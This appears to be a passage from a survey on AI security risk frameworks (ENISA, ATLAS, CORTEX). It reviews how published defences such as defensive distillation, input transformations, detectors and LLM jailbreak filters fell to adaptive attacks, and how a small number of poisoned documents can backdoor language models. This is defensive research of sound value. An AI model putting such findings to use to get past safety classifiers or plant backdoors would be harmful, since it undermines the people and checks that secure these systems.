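The calculation also depends on whose losses count. A qualified applicant whom the model wrongly rejects may lose a job, while the employer may never notice. ENISA's table has a row for existing bias in a model or its data, and Annex C suggests checks such as calibration, which tests whether a given score means the same thing for different groups. An employer that counted only its own losses would probably rank this row last, so it should also count the harm to applicants. The EU's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so some measures will be compulsory whatever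 their rank.

### Executable rules based on ATLAS

Researchers have tried to add scores to the catalogues. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns ATLAS into rules that a computer can run. The aim is for anyone with the same evidence and rules to get the same result.

An assessor first gives each control a score s from 0 to 3, based on files such as settings and security policies. For rate limits, 0 means none, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. Huang and colleagues then link each ATLAS mitigation m to a set A of mandatory controls and a set B of alternatives. The strength of the mitigation is

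μ(m) = min(lowest s in A, highest s in B)

Empty sets count as 3. A weak mandatory control therefore drags the whole mitigation down, while one strong alternative is enough.

The rules next rate how feasible each technique is for an attacker, again from 0 to 3, based on the strength of its core and optional mitigations. If any core mitigation has strength 0, feasibility is 3. Feasibility is 0 only if every core mitigation has strength 3 and every optional one has at least 2. For example, suppose a core mitigation against copying a model requires both access control and rate limits. vLLM, a program for running language models, scored 1 on access control and 0 on rate limits, so the mitigation would have strength 0 and the technique's feasibility would be 3.

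Huang and colleagues tested the rules on five open-source projects. They could assess only 15 of their 62 controls from public files, which was enough to rate 54 techniques. They had no information on how anyone used the projects, so they set the impact of every technique at 2, on a scale from 0 to 3. The overall index is the sum of feasibility times impact, with a maximum of 54 · 3 · 2 = 324. They then raised up to eight controls in each project to the top score, on paper, and ran the rules again:

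| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 |

Every index fell, but the worst case stayed the same in all five projects because some core mitigation was still missing. In a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues added two real controls to copies of KServe and vLLM: an automatic list of software components and an automatic code scan for flaws. The rating changed for only one technique in each project, which suggests that general good practice may not stop specific attacks.

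The results depend heavily on how Huang and colleagues linked mitigations to controls, and ATLAS does not specify which way of linking them is right. When they treated every linked control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. When they treated every control as an alternative, the improvements lowered the index by 10% to 23%, compared with 7% to 18% under the original rules.

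Assessors also disagreed on some scores. Two people scored 15 controls in two projects, giving the same score in 60% of cases and scores within one level of each other in 97%. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, and a 0 can raise a technique to the highest feasibility rating.

The ratings for Ultralytics, an image-analysis library, also look suspicious. It scored at least as well as vLLM on every control that applied to it, yet 42 techniques received the highest rating for Ultralytics, compared with 25 for vLLM. The most likely reason is that controls for online services did not apply to Ultralytics, and the rules count them as missing.

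Huang and colleagues also proved 302 logical properties of their rules, including that strengthening a control never makes the rules rate an attack as easier. The proofs show that the rules are consistent, but not that a technique rated 3 is easier to carry out than one rated 1. Showing that would require real attacks on the projects.

The rules also give each mitigation one strength and use it for every technique the mitigation addresses. Access control may be excellent against theft of a model file and nearly useless against a paying customer who copies the model through queries, but the rules count it equally against both. They join a list of technique-mitigation pairs to a list of mitigation-control pairs and leave out MITRE's notes on what a mitigation does against each technique.

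### Scores based on incidents

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing likelihoods. It sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5 based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and groups in the top quarter score 5. The impact I starts at 4 for every group, and *CORTEX* then adjusts it using other sources on the severity of harm.

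A formula combines the two:

U = 1 − e^(−k · L · I)

Here k reflects how cautious the organisation is. Five further factors cover the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, public exposure, and the risk left after safeguards. Finally, a simulation varies the inputs 10,000 times for each vulnerability and gives the middle and upper range of the scores.

For the employer, the incident counts are at least a starting point. Discriminatory outcomes and prompt injection both fall in the top quarter, while model extraction is near the bottom, which roughly matches the earlier reasoning about what applicants can see and do. But the counts cover every kind of AI and are not adjusted for the number of systems in use, so a common product with a low failure rate can produce more reports than a rare one that fails often. The scale is also relative, so the top quarter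 would still score 5 if all incidents became ten times rarer.

Muhammad and colleagues report that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

The formula amplifies low risks more than high ones, the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues intend, because its curve is steepest at the bottom and flattens towards the top. With k = 4, one of their suggested values for cautious organisations, even L = 1 and I = 1 give U = 0.98, so almost every vulnerability gets nearly the maximum score. Dividing L · I by its maximum of 25 would spread the scores out, but a rise in the scaled product from 0.2 to 0.4 would still add 0.25 to U, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would add only 0.05.

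CORTEX includes remaining risk as a value the assessor chooses, probably 0.75 to 0.85 for a system without logs or human oversight. The simulation also relies on an assumption, because it varies likelihood by only 10% in either direction. The true frequency of an attack could easily be several times higher or lower than the reports suggest, so a narrow range of scores mostly reflects the choice of 10%.

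The factor for regulation raises a hiring tool's score because the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk, even if that classification makes an attack no more likely or harmful. Neither CORTEX nor the ATLAS rules include the cost of a control, so an employer using either would still have to work out which controls it could afford.

### Comparisons with the authors' own proposals

Published comparisons of frameworks do little to help a team choose one. Huang and colleagues compare eight existing approaches with their own on eight features, including whether the approach uses checkable evidence, whether a computer can run its rules and how much the result depends on the assessor. Their framework gets a "yes" on all five yes-or-no features, while the only "yes" among the other eight is for ATLAS, which treats each attack separately.

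The features are the new framework's design goals, so this result was almost inevitable. A comparison of how many attacks each approach covers, or how often its publisher updates it, would have favoured ATLAS. Huang and colleagues also rate their framework's dependence on the assessor as low and the others' as medium to high. They measured agreement between assessors only for their own framework, and found 60%.

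Muhammad and colleagues likewise fault existing standards and tools for lacking adjustable factors and simulations, which are the main features of CORTEX. Their descriptions of the alternatives are not always reliable. They list four functions for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in one place and five in another. The ATLAS column in their table lists prompt injection as T1546, which has the form of an ATT&CK number. The correct ATLAS number is AML.T0051.

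Kawamoto and colleagues are more modest, but they too compare earlier taxonomies with their own on the points where theirs is strong, which are the range of damage it covers and its list of vulnerabilities for each asset. They describe ATLAS as a different kind of resource rather than a weaker one, which is fairer.

These comparisons mostly record which features a framework has. To find out which catalogue helps most, researchers could give several teams the same screening system and a different catalogue each, then have a red team attack the system. For each team, they could count the successful attacks it had failed to list, the controls it chose and the hours it spent.

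## Whether the listed controls work

Researchers have to attack a listed control to find out whether it works, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Many inventors test a new defence only against existing attacks, which were not designed to defeat it. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the tester designs it after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works. Several techniques in Annex C of ENISA's guide stopped the older attacks but then failed against adaptive ones, in some cases years before ENISA published its table.

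### Defensive distillation

ENISA gives defensive distillation as an example of a model design that may cope better with evasion. It is meant to smooth a neural network's decisions. The last step of such a network turns a raw score zᵢ for each class into a probability pᵢ, and distillation adds a setting T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high T makes the probabilities more even. The team trains one network at a high T and records its probabilities for every training example, so the label for a handwritten 7 might become "80% seven, 20% one". It then trains a second network of the same size on these softer labels, also at a high T, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use. The inventors hoped that the second network would have fewer of the blind spots that adversarial examples exploit.

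In their tests on handwritten digits, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But in July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made a distilled network misread 96.4% of digits as a digit of their choosing by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method, an older attack. The two findings are compatible because the teams used different attacks.

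In a longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distilled networks at T = 100 for digits and for small colour photographs. The earlier attacks all failed on these networks, but three new attacks each succeeded 100% of the time, so distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Training at T = 100 had made the raw scores roughly 100 times larger. When the network is run at T = 1, these larger scores push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and most of the earlier attacks needed the gradient to find adversarial examples.

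Distillation helped a little. By one measure, the attacker had to change a digit about 25% more to fool a distilled network than an ordinary one, and a photograph about 80% more. The changes were still small, and none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

ENISA's 2021 guide lists this study twice in its bibliography, and the evasion row in Annex B cites it as a source on the threat. The row that recommends distillation cites the inventors' paper, also under two reference numbers, but not this study, which broke distillation as a defence.

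### Gradient masking and altered inputs

A defence masks gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that distillation does this. ENISA lists gradient masking in a separate row from distillation, as a way to reduce the information a model gives out, so a team could adopt both and believe it had two independent defences.

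Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the main test of such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine would hold against an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the conditions its paper had set, including the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed in part.

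Four of them show how far the figures fell. Accuracy here means the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a series of steps, to make the network respond less smoothly | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image to destroy the attacker's change | Over 60% | 0% |
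| Randomised inputs | Resize and pad the image at random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a model of what normal images look like | 46% | 9% |

The last three correspond to the three techniques ENISA gives for modifying inputs: input transformation, data randomisation and input denoising. ENISA cites the randomisation paper itself. The inventors of that defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues succeeded with an attack of that kind.

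Real attackers may rarely know this much. A spammer, for example, does not have the parameters of the mail provider's filter. Athalye and colleagues concede that the input transformations may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how they work, but they argue that a convincing test should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. This seems right for a mail filter, because anyone can send it messages and many filters start from public models.

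### Detector networks

A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples before they do harm, without changing the model. ENISA suggests attaching a small extra network trained for this purpose. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including the one ENISA cites for this technique, and got past all ten. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also reports this result. ENISA's row on detectors omits the study, though readers would need it.

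One later detector compares an input with its neighbours in the data, on the assumption that adversarial examples sit in unusual places. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed adversarial examples on which the model was very confident, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, and that accuracy fell to 5%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has a much better record. The team attacks its own model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked inputs. In the notation of the earlier sections, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

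(1/n) Σ max loss(h(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over every change δ up to size ε

The inner maximum is the worst change an attacker could make to example i. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the team approximates it with a strong attack.

Adversarial training provides real but partial protection. Athalye and colleagues tested a version by Madry and colleagues as one of nine defences and could not lower its claimed robustness. When an attack could change each colour value in small photographs by at most 3% of its range, the model classified 47% of the attacked images correctly. An ordinary network classifies about 0% correctly under such an attack and 95% without one.

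Scores have risen since. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on the same kind of images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also estimated how robustness grows with model size and data, and predicted that it will level off at about 90%. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that lets teams compare defences on equal terms. ENISA called for benchmarks of this kind in 2021 and listed the paper that introduced AutoAttack in its bibliography, but neither Annex B nor Annex C cites the paper.

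These scores are for small changes to the pixels of small images. Training against one type of change gives only limited protection against others, according to Athalye and colleagues. A spammer who rewrites a sentence is making a different type of change, so a mail provider would have to run its own tests on text.

### Data sanitisation, RONI and STRIP

The controls against poisoning show a similar pattern. Data sanitisation removes unusual examples before training, on the assumption that poisoned ones look different from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested several common ways to find the unusual examples. Older attacks, which took no account of the sanitisation, failed. Adaptive attacks evaded it with poisoned data equal to only 3% of the training set. They raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3%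 to 24%, and that of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

For a mail provider that trains on 10,000 reports, 3% is 300 messages, and the spammer in the first section could send about that many from a few hundred accounts. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the provider's data well, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack. ENISA doesn't cite this paper, but it does cite one on certified defences that the same three researchers published a year earlier.

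RONI rejects a training message if adding it makes the spam filter less accurate. In a small early test by Nelson and colleagues, it caught every message from an attack meant to make the filter generally unreliable, and it rejected no ordinary mail. However, it could not detect poisoned messages aimed at one particular future email, because these hardly affect the filter's accuracy on other mail. A company that wanted to keep a competitor's bid out of a customer's inbox would use this second kind of attack.

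STRIP blends an input with clean ones and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually constant. Gao and colleagues, who invented it, set it to reject 1% of clean images by mistake and found that it missed fewer than 1% of images with a trigger. They acknowledged that it is weaker against backdoors that work only on inputs from certain classes. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced backdoors whose triggers differ from one input to the next, and STRIP could not distinguish inputs with these triggers from clean ones. STRIP is therefore a reasonable check for simple, fixed triggers, but a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

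Later evidence on language models strongly supports ENISA's warning that enlarging the training set helps less against backdoors. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes from scratch and found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

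### Differential privacy

Differential privacy differs from the other controls because its protection rests on a proof. Most practical training methods satisfy a slightly looser version of the definition given earlier, with a second number, δ. For a training procedure M and datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main guarantee fails, and teams often set it to about one in 100,000.

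The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker studies a hospital's model and decides whether a neighbour's record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. If the record was there, the chance of a (correct) yes is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. If it was not, the chance of a (false) yes is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. So

rate of correct yes answers ≤ e^ε · rate of false yes answers + δ

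This holds for every attack, including adaptive attacks and those that nobody has invented yet, provided that the software implements the method correctly.

The price is accuracy. Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, trained networks to read handwritten digits at three levels of privacy. The last column below applies the inequality to an attacker who accepts a false yes rate of 1%:

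| ε | Accuracy on digits | Most correct yes answers possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 95% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 97% | No limit below 100% |
| No privacy | 98.3% | No limit |

At ε = 8, the inequality no longer rules out an attacker who is right every time, though real attacks may be much less accurate.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on the small photographs described above, at ε = 8 and without extra public data. The previous best was 71.7%, so the methods are improving quickly, but ordinary networks reach 95% or more. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces the loss of accuracy considerably. For a hospital, whether the privacy is worth losing a few points of accuracy depends on what the model decides, because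 a model that suggests appointment times can tolerate more errors than one that reads scans.

### Defences for language models

Developers try to protect language models from prompt injection and jailbreaks by writing warnings into the models' instructions, training the models to ignore hostile text, or filtering their input.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of these and other types. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Athalye and colleagues had found much the same for images seven years earlier. In both cases, the defences had seemed effective because their inventors had mostly tested them against a fixed set of existing attacks.

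For the mail assistant in the earlier examples, this result strongly supports OWASP's "least model privilege", because withholding permissions protects the inbox even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. A filter that has to recognise hostile text can't offer the same assurance. The drawback is that some users want the assistant to forward mail.

### Why a broken control looks like a proven one

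The tables don't distinguish these cases. ENISA's Annex C lists both defensive distillation and differential privacy as techniques that "the literature provides", each with a few reference numbers. A team working down the list could spend a month on distillation and gain almost nothing.

Even methods listed in the same row can differ greatly in effectiveness. ENISA's examples for adding adversarial examples to the training data include cascade adversarial training, in which a second model learns from examples made to fool a first. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, this method kept about 15% accuracy, while the version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues kept over 70% against changes of the same size. ENISA cites the paper on the weaker method in this row and puts the paper by Madry and colleagues under resilient model design instead. The row also includes a paper critical of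 the control, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*.

The problem arises because ENISA built the table from a literature review. Such a review collects papers that propose a defence, but papers that break one tend to be filed under attacks. The other catalogues have no column for test results either. ATLAS grades the evidence for attacks but not for mitigations, and Kawamoto and colleagues mark only where research is lacking.

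A table with test results would need more upkeep, and it may be reasonable to leave room for techniques that improve. ENISA warned generally that adaptive attackers can bypass some controls, but this warning applies equally to every row, so it gives a reader no reason to prefer adversarial training to distillation.

### Imperfect controls and layers

ENISA argues that imperfect measures "can still raise the bar for attackers". Kawamoto and colleagues likewise rely on several layers of defence. Ordinary security also uses imperfect measures, such as door locks that a locksmith can open.

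Athalye and colleagues reject one version of the argument. They write that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is correct as a claim about models, but a mail provider also cares about its opponents' costs. A defence that makes each spam message ten times as expensive to prepare could put some spammers out of business. However, the extra cost has to recur. If a spammer can find one wording that works and send it a million times, even a day's work on that wording adds very little to the cost of each message.

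The evidence on layering defences is mixed and depends on what the layers are. Stacking similar defences inside one model has done badly. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no more protection than adversarial training alone, and that adding thermometer encoding reduced protection. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but under adaptive attack this fell to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone. The combined model probably did worse because it had trained against a weaker attack.

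Separate filters around a language model have done better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one filter on what users send to a model and another on what it answers. In Anthropic's automated test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to break the system, and within a week four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge. The filters had not made jailbreaks impossible, but an attack that had been easy now took skilled people days.

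As with the employer's controls, the failure rates of two layers multiply only if the layers fail independently. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *STACK* on a similar arrangement of filters they had built. Ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of the time on their set of dangerous requests. An attack that targeted the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time, far more often than multiplying the failure rates from the ordinary tests would have predicted.

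Layers of different kinds should be less likely to fail together. For the mail provider, these might be a robust filter, a limit on how many messages each account can send, and a rule that a new account's reports don't count for a month. Wording that fools the filter doesn't affect the other two. But this reasoning is based on how the controls work, and nobody seems to have tested such a combination under adaptive attack.

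### An evidence grade for controls

A grade would let a reader see at a glance what testing a control has been through. Four levels would probably be enough:

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | A mathematical guarantee, with its numbers | Differential privacy with a stated ε and δ |
| Withstood | Independent testers attacked it adaptively and confirmed a stated figure | Adversarial training on small photographs |
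| Untested | No independent adaptive test | A newly published detector |
| Broken | An adaptive attack removed most of the claimed protection | Defensive distillation |

The grade should apply to a specific technique rather than a table row, because a row such as "choose a more resilient model design" covers both good and useless designs. It should also refer to a precise claim, which Athalye and colleagues suggest should state the accuracy, the maximum size of the attacker's changes, and what the attacker knows. A control could then be graded "withstood" for attackers who can only send queries and "broken" for those who have the model's parameters. The first grade may be the relevant one for a hospital that keeps its model on its own servers.

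The way testers combine their attacks matters as well. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, but on different images. Reporting the stronger attack alone gives an accuracy of 70%. A real attacker can try both on every image, which leaves 40%. If A is the set of attacks and h(a(xᵢ)) is the model's answer to image i after attack a, the figure to report is

(1/n) Σ min 1[h(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ], where the minimum is over the attacks a in A

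so that an image counts as correct only if the model survives every attack on it.

A checklist cannot replace such a test. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as larger allowed changes not helping the attacker, and cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Other researchers began to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the checks and still owe its apparent strength to hidden gradients.

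Publication is not enough to show that a defence works, since all the defences that failed in 2018 had passed peer review at a leading conference. Someone other than the inventor should test the defence, and the inventor should release the code. Only four of the nine papers had complete code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote.

The entry should state how much accuracy the control loses, how much computing time it adds and how many inputs it wrongly rejects, because a filter could stop every attack simply by blocking every message. The entry also needs a date, because later attacks can defeat a control that once looked effective. In early 2016 distillation had good published results and no known failure, but researchers had broken it by August. ATLAS could keep such a grade up to date through its monthly releases, unlike ENISA's static table.

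A publisher cannot use adaptive attacks on a model to evaluate organisational controls, such as staff training or an asset inventory. It would have to compare how many incidents occur at organisations that use a control and at similar ones that don't.

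## What incidents and industry surveys show

ATLAS marks attacks that someone has carried out in practice, even if only once. A team with a limited budget also needs to know how often each attack happens. Researchers have tried to find out by examining public incident records and questioning people who run machine-learning systems.

### Attack scenarios and code repositories in 2022

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, made an early attempt to check ATLAS against other records. They describe their material as 89 real-world attack scenarios, of which 15 came from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers. They found the 60 by searching the database for "attack" in entries from 2018 to 2022 and removing duplicates.

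Only 13 of the 60 records involved a tactic or technique from ATLAS or its parent ATT&CK, and merging similar ones left eight. The results are therefore based on 37 scenarios in total.

Few of the eight are attacks on a deployed model. In one, poachers got past the security system of a wildlife park and killed four rhinos, which may count as evasion. Two others describe research on Tesla's Autopilot. In another, fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice and steal $35 million, but they did not attack an AI system. The list also includes the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, which did not involve machine learning.

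The 14 academic papers heavily affect the counts. Preparing an attack on a particular model was the most common tactic, appearing in 30 scenarios, including all 14 papers. A paper on adversarial examples nearly always involves making some, so the tactic's high count is weak evidence about what criminals do.

Tidjon and Khomh report 32 scenarios that were missing from ATLAS, although their counts of eight and 14 add up to 22. ATLAS or ATT&CK already named every technique in these scenarios, so ATLAS lacked case studies rather than kinds of attack. But the method could hardly have produced any other result, because it dropped the records that matched no known technique, and those were the best place to find a gap in ATLAS.

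The second half of the study is about software flaws. Tidjon and Khomh took 845 machine-learning projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), and nine packages from a database of Python security advisories. They searched the GitHub projects' discussions for words such as "vuln" and "attack", but only 11 projects had usable information. These projects and the nine packages yielded 226 CVE numbers, so the findings come from 20 of the 854 repositories.

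Nearly all the flaws are of kinds that occur in any software. Some let an attacker crash a program, and others let an attacker read off-limits memory or run their own code. Many came from third-party components. In TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, the file-transfer tool curl accounted for 17 flaws and the database SQLite for 16. TensorFlow was among the projects with the most flaws, but Tidjon and Khomh point out that its maintainers may disclose more than others do.

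ATLAS has no column for vulnerabilities, so it lists none of these flaws. ENISA covers them with a general entry on vulnerable components, which is enough because ordinary scanners can find such flaws by their CVE numbers.

### Misuse and unreliable output in 2025

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated from May 30 to November 17, 2025, into nine classes. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and the supply chain for seven (5%). The other six classes, which include poisoning, adversarial attacks, privacy and model theft, accounted for the remaining nine.

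The paper contradicts itself about this sample. Its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. Huwyler does not explain the rules for assigning an incident to a class or report that a second person repeated the coding. Every incident fitted a class, which the paper presents as evidence for the taxonomy, but a complete fit is easy to achieve with classes as broad as "misuse".

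The misuse class covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which someone manipulates a model, along with deepfakes and disinformation, in which the model may work as its user intends. Huwyler gives no separate figures for these, so a security team cannot tell how many of the 81 cases were attacks on AI systems.

Whether such events are security threats depends on whose system is at risk. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an attack that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Under this definition, a chatbot inventing a court case is not a security incident, because nobody attacked the chatbot. If a bank pays a fraudster who used a cloned voice, the bank has a serious security problem but the voice generator does not, and hardening the bank's own models would not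 help.

The definition makes sense for a table of attacks on models. A company's list of everything that can go wrong with AI should be wider, and Huwyler's result is useful for that list despite the weak coding. The result also agrees with OWASP's finding that misinformation is common in incident records.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Surveys can cover incidents that never made the news. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them large. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models.

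Kumar and colleagues then asked each organisation to choose, from a list of 11, the attack that would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Supply chain, software dependencies and three others | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Adversarial examples came close to the bottom, though evasion has by far the most references in ENISA's table. Poisoning may have come first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. One of the companies mentioned it. The zeros for conventional software problems may not mean that the organisations were unconcerned about them, because each could choose only one answer. Separately, one analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing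 and malware on the box."

These answers measure fear. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) had, and their descriptions divide as follows:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
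| Stolen computing time, a botnet or intercepted traffic | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on models are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The employer in the screening example has to expect much the same. One report of poisoning was vague. The other involved a partner company's employees, who feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. IsecT says ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards such insiders.

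Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents about the biggest security challenges in their work with AI. Respondents mentioned ordinary security 35 times and attacks on models 21 times. Their later ratings of particular attacks deserve less trust, because some respondents gave a high relevance rating to a nonsensical attack invented as a check. The real attacks still scored significantly higher.

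### What outsiders can reach

A practitioner can report access rights more reliably than attacks, since nobody has to notice anything first. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what people outside their organisations could see or change. They compared the answers with what published attacks require:

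| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with the model's parameters | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the parameters | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |

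Every attack is therefore possible somewhere, but the version of evasion that researchers find easiest to study is the one least often possible. Researchers also tend to assume an unusual number of queries. The attacks in eight of the evasion papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit.

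The figures for poisoning are probably too low, because they count only direct access to the finished training set. 18% of respondents took more than half of their data, or an unknown share, from public sources that an attacker might alter. Grosse and colleagues also found that most poisoning papers assumed the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the data, which few attackers would. But Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models using a far smaller share, so poisoning may be more practical than that finding suggests.

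Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Of the respondents, 48.1% further trained someone else's model and 88.8% used open-source code. Given these figures, the supply chain looks more important than it did in the 2020 answers.

More recent evidence from practitioners is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With only 12 people, a few different answers could change that result. But it fits the earlier surveys and suggests that the people who build models are not always the ones looking for attacks on them.

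### Do real attackers compute gradients?

An attacker can use a model's gradients to find the small changes to an input that will most increase the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers in practice use simple tactics instead, and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples.

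Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for incidents that involved gradients and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

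The phishing data covers only pages the model was unsure about, so it would miss a well-made adversarial example, which can leave a model very confident in its wrong answer. The data is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

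Their explanation is economic. If an attack takes q queries at a price of c each and t hours of work at a wage of w, then

cost of attack = q · c + t · w

Researchers usually report only q, the number of queries an attack uses. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The faster team's method is better for a criminal who can send queries almost for free.

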